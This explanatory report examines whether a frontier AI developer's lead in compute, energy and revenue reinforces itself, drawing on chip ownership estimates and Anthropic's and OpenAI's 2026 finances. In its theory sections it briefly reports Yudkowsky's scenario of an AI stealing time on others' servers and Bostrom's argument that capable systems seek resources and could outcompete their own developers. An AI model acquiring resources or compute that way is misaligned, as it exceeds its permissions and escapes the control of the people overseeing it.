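# Compute and energy in the race between AI developers: whether an early lead reinforces itself

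## How a lead in AI could reinforce itself: the basic ideas

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete for compute, the computing capacity (mainly specialised chips in data centers) they use to develop and run their models. They also compete for the electricity to power those chips. The few companies that build some of the world's most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are known as frontier developers. Some researchers suspect that the leading developer can use its lead to get more compute, and use that compute to extend its lead, until nobody can catch it. Others expect rivals to copy what works and close the gap, as rivals have with most technologies. Which view is right affects how much power one company or country might end up holding. The question also affects how developers behave now, because a developer that expects the winner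 to take everything has a reason to hurry.

### What developers do with compute

Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, step by step, until the model does well on a huge body of text and other data. The final training run, which produces the model that customers see, takes a small part of the research compute budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that final runs made up 9.6% of it. The rest went to experiments at various scales, to generating artificial training data and to models that OpenAI never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the calculation because experiments leave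 chips idle more often.

Developers also need compute for inference, which is running a finished model to serve users or do work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute split at roughly half research and half inference, with a larger research share in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research and development as the bulk of AI companies' compute spending, so the balance may differ between companies or be shifting. Using chips to serve customers earns money now but leaves fewer for experiments that may help make a better model later.

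More compute has tended to give better models. The best recent measurement comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. That would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, while doubling the compute would raise it only to about 56%. The top models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and at the frontier compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

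That result is easy to overstate because it mostly describes growth over time, whereas at any one moment the leading developers' total compute differs by a factor of perhaps three. Mertens and colleagues also relied on outside estimates of training compute for the largest commercial models, and they left out reasoning models, which do much of their computation at inference time. Still, the finding explains why developers want chips so badly, and why having slightly more of them does not by itself put a developer far ahead.

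AI chips need a lot of power in a small space. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. On those figures, a million chips need about 2.5 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of an Nvidia cabinet, a little over two meters tall, whose 72 chips use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of an ordinary server cabinet. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. A developer cannot use the chips it buys without a power connection, so compute is commonly measured in gigawatts of capacity. The other common measure is H100-equivalents, which express a mixed stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s.

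### The loop, and what works against it

In a reinforcing loop, an advantage produces more of the same advantage. In AI, the suspected loop starts when a developer's model is somewhat better than its rivals' and more customers pay for it. The developer uses the money to rent more chips, run more experiments and do a larger training run, which makes its next model better still. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes OpenAI's business in these terms and concludes that "the cycle compounds". Friar is OpenAI's chief financial officer and needs to finance its buildout, so this is better evidence of the company's strategy than of whether the strategy works.

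A better model can also strengthen a developer's lead without bringing in more money. It can help with research by writing code and running experiments, so that the developer learns more from the chips it already has. It can also help the developer get more work out of those chips. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026) reported that one of the company's models had helped to rewrite the software that serves its models, which cut serving costs by 20%. A developer can spend a saving like that on research.

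This loop does not necessarily favor the leader, because every frontier developer runs it. The leader's advantage grows only if it gains more from the loop than its rivals do.

Other forces shrink leads, mainly diffusion, the spread of techniques and capabilities from leaders to followers. As Denain and Wu point out, followers read publications, hear rumors, study how a leading model behaves, or train on its outputs, a practice known as distillation. Sometimes followers only need to learn that something can be done. They can then skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. If a leader stopped improving, a comparable model would soon be available almost for free. Leads also shrink because of the diminishing returns in the test scores above, where each further step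 up takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took.

### A factor above or below one

Whether a feedback loop increases or shrinks an advantage depends on how much of that advantage each round returns. Suppose a developer has 10 more units of compute than its follower. Chips age and models become outdated, so the developer has to rebuild its advantage each round from what the previous advantage brought in. If each round returns 1.2 times the previous advantage, the lead grows to 12 units after one round, but if it returns 0.8 times, the lead shrinks to 8.

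| Round | Advantage at 1.2 per round | Advantage at 0.8 per round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 1.1 |

The loop exists in both columns, but in the second, each round's advantage produces a smaller one in the next. The size of a lead therefore doesn't show whether it is growing. If a lead of 50 units is multiplied by 0.8 each round and a lead of 10 units by 1.2, the second lead is larger after four rounds.

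How fast an advantage grows depends as much on the length of a round as on the factor. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron there led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because the reactor needed the small share of neutrons that arrived late to get the factor above one. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same arithmetic applies to AI, though Yudkowsky does not argue that AI resembles uranium. At a factor of 1.2 per round, an advantage doubles in just under four rounds. That takes seven or eight years if a round means building a large data center, which takes around two years, but less than one year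 if a round means three months of better software on existing chips.

A real factor is unlikely to stay constant, so a lead that grew one year may not grow the next. The factor could start above one and fall as good ideas get harder to find, or rise as AI takes over more of the research.

### From Good to the compute-centred accounts

The idea that AI progress could reinforce itself predates the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument covers only design and leaves out chip factories, customers and competitors.

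Yudkowsky turned Good's claim into a question about returns on investment. If a system uses its intelligence to improve itself, does it get back less than it put in, about the same, or far more? In the explosive case, where it gets back far more, the system does not have to wait for new chip factories because it can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other people's servers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate the world if it chose to, a position he calls a decisive strategic advantage. Much depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises the reasoning. Leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of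 the next. In a slow takeoff, the follower goes through the same stages soon after the leader, and their relative positions change little. If progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader completes its takeoff.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a mostly admiring review of the book, collects several of the critics' immediate replies. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, so there is no single place where one project could improve it much faster than the rest of the world does. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that growing complexity might block machines' progress.

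Those debates treated hardware mostly as a background condition, but between 2024 and 2026 chips, power and money became central. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, models a developer whose compute doubles every six months and has to be split between customers, capability research and safety research. The pace of progress is the research productivity of the developer's current AI model multiplied by the square root of research compute, so four times the compute gives twice the pace. Productivity rises as the AI improves, until research runs ten times as fast for the same compute. On the paper's calibrated path, capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its scale and about three months to cover the second.

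A follower on the same path three months behind would therefore be only halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top, even though the delay between them had not grown. This illustrates Bostrom's point with numbers, but the numbers are assumptions, including the tenfold speed-up that produces the abrupt finish.

### What kind of lead, and whose

A lead is how far one developer is ahead of another, measured in months, capability or compute. It can grow by one measure but not by another. In the example just given, the lead in capability widened while the lead in months stayed constant. A lead in compute can also grow in absolute terms while shrinking in proportion. If the leader goes from 110 units of compute to 215 while the follower goes from 100 to 200, the lead grows from 10 units to 15 but falls from 10% to 7.5%.

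Market dominance also differs from strategic dominance. A company that dominates a market sells most of the product and can charge more for it, but it still pays taxes, obeys courts and depends on suppliers. Strategic dominance, in Bostrom's sense, would mean that no court or army could stop its holder. In a guest passage in Grace's post, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group rarely gets from market dominance to strategic dominance, because the rest of the world does more research than it does and because selling a technology usually pays better than hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so by the same arithmetic it would need a jump of about 200-fold. That is still enormous, but higher spending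 alone has made the required jump much smaller than it was twelve years ago.

Arguments about leads also go wrong when they confuse three different contests. One is between AI systems and everyone else. Bostrom argued that almost any final goal gives a capable system a reason to acquire resources, including compute. A company could beat all its rivals and then lose this contest to its own model. The relevant evidence is about how AI systems behave and how well developers control them, which sales figures don't show.

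Countries also compete with one another in AI, and the size of their power grids matters in this race. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW is about 5% of average generating capacity in the United States, 2.5% in China and 90% in the United Kingdom. Unlike companies, governments can also restrict exports or nationalize companies. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, models this race as a contest between two economic blocs. It separates the capacity for dominance from the intent to use it. Results about blocs may not hold for companies, which can learn from one another more easily because they can share suppliers and a labor market.

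There is more data on the contest between companies than on the others, and its competitors are also the least independent of one another. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents from cloud providers including Google, whose own laboratory competes with it. SpaceX, which also develops frontier models, rents out capacity to both Anthropic and Google. When one of these companies gets ahead and buys more compute, some of the money goes to a rival.

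## Who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them

The company that owns a chip is often not the company whose models run on it. For example, xAI opened Colossus 1, a data center near Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its own models. SpaceX later bought xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the entire site, which has more than 220,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Those chips count as SpaceX's when compute is grouped by owner and as Anthropic's when it is grouped by user. AI compute looks far more concentrated when grouped by owner.

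### Five companies own most of the chips

Very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI has also published lower figures, about two-thirds and about 60%. A correction probably explains the difference. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted about a million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips a second time under "Other" owners. Removing them reduced the world total by about 5%, enough to raise a 67% share to roughly 71%.

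The 71% covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, weighted by each chip's rated calculations per second. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are few so far. Epoch AI counts chips when the buyer receives them, even though installation can take months, and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Most of the stock is so new that retirements make little difference.

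Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys, but it has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then checks the result against what each company spent on equipment. By this estimate, Microsoft is the largest buyer, with about 21%. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which Epoch AI assigns entirely to them, so the five hyperscalers' share of all AI compute is higher than their share of Nvidia's sales.

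Google is the largest single owner of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's stock at around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total. Nearly 4 million of that comes from TPUs, the chips Google designs. Meta owns roughly a tenth of the world total.

Ownership of AI chips may not keep concentrating. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, planned to start selling them directly to Anthropic. The longer shift from public to private ownership looks harder to reverse. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which tracked 500 large systems built since 2019, found that companies' share of computing power rose rapidly while the share held by governments and universities fell.

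Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the top American hyperscalers. That figure leaves out chips they rent in other countries and chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled stock in two ways. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted, and scales that number up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each sells. Combined, they give a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, and adding it would raise China's share to 8 or 9%.

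The split by location is similar. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Location doesn't always match ownership, since American companies also build data centers abroad and Chinese companies rent compute offshore. Still, all of these estimates put China's share at about a tenth or less, unless smuggling was near the top of its estimated range.

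### Five developers with overlapping estimates

In the race between developers, the chips a developer uses matter more directly than the chips it owns. In September 2026 Epoch AI published compute estimates for the five developers it believes have the most. The estimates cover all the compute each developer uses for research, training and inference, on owned or rented chips. The growth column shows the 2025 median divided by the 2024 median.

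| Developer | End of 2024, median (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025, median | End of 2025, 90% interval | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.0× |
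| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.0× |

Developers rarely say how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers with Monte Carlo models. The computer picks a plausible value for every uncertain input, calculates the developer's compute, and repeats this many times with new values. The middle result is the median, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. The intervals are reliable only if the input ranges are, and some of those ranges are guesses.

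The estimate of OpenAI's compute has the firmest basis because the company has published its power capacity, which grew from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into compute by assuming that OpenAI's chips resemble what Nvidia was selling when OpenAI added them. The main doubt is whether the 1.9 GW covers only computing equipment or also cooling and the rest of the building. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on computing equipment alone. If the figure covers the whole building, OpenAI would have had just over a million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which supports the higher estimate based on computing equipment alone.

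The estimate of DeepMind's compute starts from the about 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owns. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of these were installed and running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief says about half of the company's AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half, mostly to serve business customers, and 57% of the other half. The average is 46%, which gives an estimate of 1.58 million H100-equivalents for DeepMind.

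Because of those two guesses, nobody can confidently rank OpenAI and DeepMind. DeepMind's share of Google's working chips could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. At 51%, DeepMind would match the median estimate for OpenAI, and there is evidence for both a higher and a lower share. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that training for DeepMind alone takes about 40% of Google's compute, which would put DeepMind's total well above half once inference is added. But Google also needs chips for search, advertising, maps and self-driving cars, and it rents chips to outside customers.

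One company can clearly rank above another even when the ranges of their estimates overlap. Epoch AI points out that both estimates may depend on the same unknown, such as Nvidia's total sales, and so rise and fall together. This doesn't help much in ranking OpenAI and DeepMind, because OpenAI's estimate depends mainly on what a power figure means and DeepMind's on how Google divides its chips.

Anthropic's interval also overlaps with OpenAI's, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had less compute, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025. The size of the gap is less clear. The main source is a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of its own. OpenAI has an interest in how that comparison looks, so Epoch AI used a wide range around the number.

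Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. If its compute had been in the same proportion, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents. That is probably too low, since Anthropic was getting 500,000 to 700,000 from two Amazon campuses alone and rented many other chips from Amazon and Google. Its spending may have risen late in the year, and the chips that Amazon and Google design are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's.

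The estimate for Meta is much less certain than the one for SpaceXAI. Meta uses a large part of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and doesn't disclose how much is left for its AI laboratory, so Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory's share is between 33% and 80% and calls this "pretty rough". Most of SpaceXAI's chips stood in two large data centers that the company has described in detail. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000, but the company ranks fifth with either figure.

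### No developer has a dominant share

At the end of 2025, the developer with the most compute had about three times as much as the one in fifth place and perhaps 1.5 times as much as the one in third. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic had narrowed over the year. OpenAI's median estimate was 1.8 times Anthropic's at the end of 2024 and 1.5 times at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI fell further behind the top. If compute alone produced a runaway leader, we would expect the leader to have grown fastest, but by these medians Anthropic did. One year of uncertain estimates can't settle the question, and the 2024 figures are less reliable than those for 2025.

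The gaps in research compute may have been smaller still. OpenAI used half of its compute, roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, for research and training. Google's accounts are weak evidence that DeepMind had about a million. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, so on the median estimate it had at least 600,000 for this work. If research compute is what improves the next model, the three developers were fairly close.

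The ranking of developers by compute also differs from their ranking by capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's combined index of model capabilities (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic had probably been third in compute eleven months earlier. It has added a great deal of capacity since then, so the record doesn't prove that compute is unimportant, but a moderate disadvantage clearly didn't keep Anthropic from competing.

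The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI account for 20% to 30% of the running capacity, and DeepMind and Meta's laboratory add roughly 15%, for a total of 35% to 45%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and including those chips could add another 5 percentage points, which would bring the top of the range to half.

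OpenAI's share was between 10% and 15%. Much of the remaining compute ran recommendation systems at companies such as Meta and Google. Smaller developers, companies serving freely downloadable models, and people working on video, biology and robotics probably used much of the rest.

Concentrated ownership could still decide the race between developers if owners stopped renting to rivals. If Google had given DeepMind all of its working chips at the end of 2025, for example, DeepMind would have had about twice as much compute as OpenAI. This was unrealistic within a single year, because Google would have had to give up cloud revenue, break contracts and take chips from its own products. But an owner can shift chips to its own laboratory as contracts expire, and a developer that rents has no equivalent reserve. Renters are partly protected because they can choose between several owners. Anthropic,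 for instance, uses chips from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave.

The record for the largest AI data center has also passed from company to company. Epoch AI found that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that sites used by Google, SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record. At that rate, the record size more than triples in a year, and this growth has so far given rivals repeated chances to catch up.

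### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI had not updated its estimates for individual developers by late November 2026, so the evidence for this year is indirect. Most of it suggests that Anthropic has been closing the gap with OpenAI. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Colossus 1 gave Anthropic about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's campus in Indiana added around 200,000 in the first half of the year. Together, these equal about 40% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Some outside forecasters predicted in the spring that OpenAI and Anthropic would be about level by the end of 2026, with 5 to 6 GW each.

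SpaceX's fleet has grown to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but renting out Colossus 1 left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million in mid-2026. Google was due to start renting another 110,000 of SpaceX's chips in October, equivalent to roughly 280,000 H100s. SpaceX evidently would rather collect rent from two of its rivals than use all of its compute to compete with them. A developer that expected a compute lead to decide the race soon would be unlikely to rent chips to its rivals unless it badly needed the money.

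The total is also growing so fast that any ranking goes out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than the median estimate for any developer's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

Some companies that use others' chips may also become owners. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes plans for its own data centers. For now, Anthropic still rents its compute. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), and it reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion on compute in the second quarter alone.

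### How long the leaders can outgrow the industry

Because the top developers use a minority of the world's chips, they can grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI calls this room for growth "headroom" and illustrates it with two developers that together use 20% of the world's compute. Suppose their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

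The table starts with the world's compute at 100 units. The last column shows the share of each year's new chips that the two developers would need, assuming nobody transfers old ones.

| Year | World | Two developers | Their share of all chips | Their share of the year's new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
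| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |

Chip supply becomes tight earlier than the two developers' share of all chips suggests. By the third year they need more than half of the chip industry's output, and by the fifth nearly all of it. After about five years and seven months they would be using every AI chip in the world, at which point the example stops making sense.

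Epoch AI's assumptions were reasonable when it chose them. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years, and the world's had tripled in 2025. Growth in the world total now looks slower. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. If the world total grew at that rate instead of tripling, the two developers would use 59% of it after two and a half years and all of it in less than four. There is also less room to grow if more developers are growing this fast. The five largest together started from about 38%, using median estimates of their compute and assuming a three-month installation delay. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would use all of it in a little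 over three years.

In practice the developers would slow down well before that. Other users have signed long contracts for many of the remaining chips, and a developer that wants those chips has to buy out the contract holders. Companies such as Meta earn a lot from their recommendation systems and have little reason to give up the chips that run them. OpenAI's forecast already implies some slowing. The company expects power capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold a year before.

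Once the leading developers can no longer increase their combined share of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chip production is already limiting the buildout and that new factories take years. Money is another limit. Epoch AI calculates that to keep the top developers' compute growing fourfold a year from then on, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, even with chips getting better value each year. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is already almost 1% of the world's annual output, so spending can grow that fast only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

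Progress would continue if growth slowed, because even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep improving. But competition between developers would change. While other users still hold a large enough share of the chips, OpenAI and Anthropic can both quadruple their compute by taking over some of that share. After that, one leading developer can grow faster than the total chip supply only if another's share falls, and which one grows depends largely on which can pay more for the next batch of chips.

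## How revenue buys compute and compute earns revenue

A developer can pay more than its rivals for the next batch of chips if it earns more, or if investors expect it to. In the reinforcing loop, a better model brings in money for more chips, which help build the next model. Anthropic and OpenAI are the best test so far of how well this loop works. Both make their money mainly by selling AI, both rent nearly all of their compute, and Anthropic started with much less of it. Anthropic also had to disclose its finances before its shares began trading in November 2026, so they are better documented than OpenAI's.

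### Customers follow good models, and can leave again

At the end of 2025 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $9 billion a year. Epoch AI puts the rate at $30 billion three months later, and Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had passed $47 billion. Much of the new demand was for Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and Cowork, a similar tool for office work. The demand surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and Anthropic then scrambled to find chips. Since the customers came before the chips to serve them, the products, rather than a large reserve of capacity, must have attracted them.

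Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, according to the company's amended prospectus (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth of 47% a quarter, if sustained, would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. To explain the slowdown, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to users' dislike of several Anthropic models and a strong new model from OpenAI, and mentions that summer may be a weak season. Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

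Outsiders can't separate these causes, but there is strong evidence that customers respond to a model's quality. They respond just as readily when a rival has the better model, so a better model brings in revenue quickly but doesn't secure it for long. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's fixed obligations to suppliers with customers who can leave at any time.

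### Revenue and investors' money become contracts

The step from money to compute is the best documented part of the loop. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Investors paid for part of that growth. According to press reports that Epoch AI used, Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025, as of that December, was $4.5 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $5.2 billion before depreciation. On those figures, customers covered less than half of the company's costs and investors covered the rest. By mid-2026 revenue roughly covered operating costs, but Anthropic had raised another $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Spending that ran ahead of revenue has also put investors off. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars*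 (2026) linked weaker demand for OpenAI's shares to its heavy spending on compute.

With this backing, Anthropic has signed contracts for far more than it earns. It disclosed about $895.4 billion of commitments in its amended filing of November 2026, most of them for compute and infrastructure. A week earlier, Forlini had reported up to $567 billion from the first version of the filing. The newer total is probably higher because it counts commitments of every kind. The table shows some of the largest contracts. The cloud figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the SpaceX total from Forlini, and the last two rows from the analyst Nick Patience.

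| Supplier | Commitment | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | Anthropic owes it even if it leaves the capacity unused |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Anthropic owes it even if it leaves the capacity unused |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Anthropic owes it even if it leaves the capacity unused |
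| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | Nscale still has to find financing |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may terminate, because Lambda missed a lease deadline |

According to *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's capacity will grow from 1.4 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028 if its suppliers deliver. The 2027 figure is close to OpenAI's forecast of its own capacity.

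A signed contract is weaker evidence of available compute than a running chip. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments could still fall through, because a party can terminate or because the supplier lacks financing, a site or a permit. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the financial newsletter *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that nearly all of this amount is due after September 2027.

Anthropic expects its nearer-term payments to total $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, more than the $67.8 billion it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It has in effect bet that compute will keep increasing its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors gives two scenarios for revenue over the same twelve months: $81.7 billion if growth slows further, and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. The payments would take 85% of revenue in the slower scenario and 36%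 in the faster one.

### What the new compute earns

Anthropic seems to have more demand than it can serve. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude had hit usage limits that slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figures were 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of these limits are plan allowances, which a company might set to sell more expensive plans rather than because it lacks chips. But the large gap between Claude and the other two suggests that more capacity would bring in more revenue.

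Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. The first quarter's compute cost comes from press reports, and the other figures come from the filings or are calculated from them.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3 billion | about $1.60 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

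Between the first quarter and the second, Anthropic's revenue rose by about $2.70 for each extra dollar it spent on compute. Between the second and the third, it rose by about $1.25. These figures don't measure the profit on serving customers, because the compute spending includes research and because chips that arrive late in a quarter have little time to earn revenue before it ends. The drop could reflect diminishing returns, but a single quarter's change is too little evidence to establish a trend.

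Anthropic's explanation is that it paid more for its compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought about $5.0 billion of compute, half the total, under short-term commitments. It told investors that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

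That operating loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, whose value rose along with the company's. So a developer that underestimates demand can still buy compute at short notice and profit from it, though less than if it had planned ahead. The profit shrinks further when chips are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by around 30% in early 2026, and considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely causes.

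### Serving customers uses chips that research needs

There is less evidence that more compute leads to a better next model. Customers and research compete for the same chips, so when customers are already hitting limits, every chip that Anthropic keeps for research means turning away paid work. A popular developer therefore gives up more revenue to do research than a rival with chips to spare.

Suppose one developer has 1.9 GW and uses half of it to serve customers, while another has 1.4 GW and uses a third. They have 0.95 GW and 0.93 GW left for research, almost the same amount. Serving more customers can therefore slow a developer's research until the revenue pays for more chips.

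Developers keep some of their chips for research instead of using them all to serve customers, because they expect research to decide the next round of competition. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. But the test scores that Mertens and colleagues compared suggest that extra research compute brings only a modest improvement by itself.

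Anthropic took on a great deal of compute from May 2026 onwards, lost ground to OpenAI over the summer, and set a new capability record in November. Perhaps new compute takes half a year to produce a more capable model, or perhaps the two companies were simply releasing models in turn.

### Anthropic passed OpenAI with less compute

At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that some competitors were taking too much risk with their spending. OpenAI was the obvious target. Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI had told investors that having much more compute gave it an advantage. Kim thought that Anthropic would be hurt by having underestimated demand, and the third-quarter accounts show that it was.

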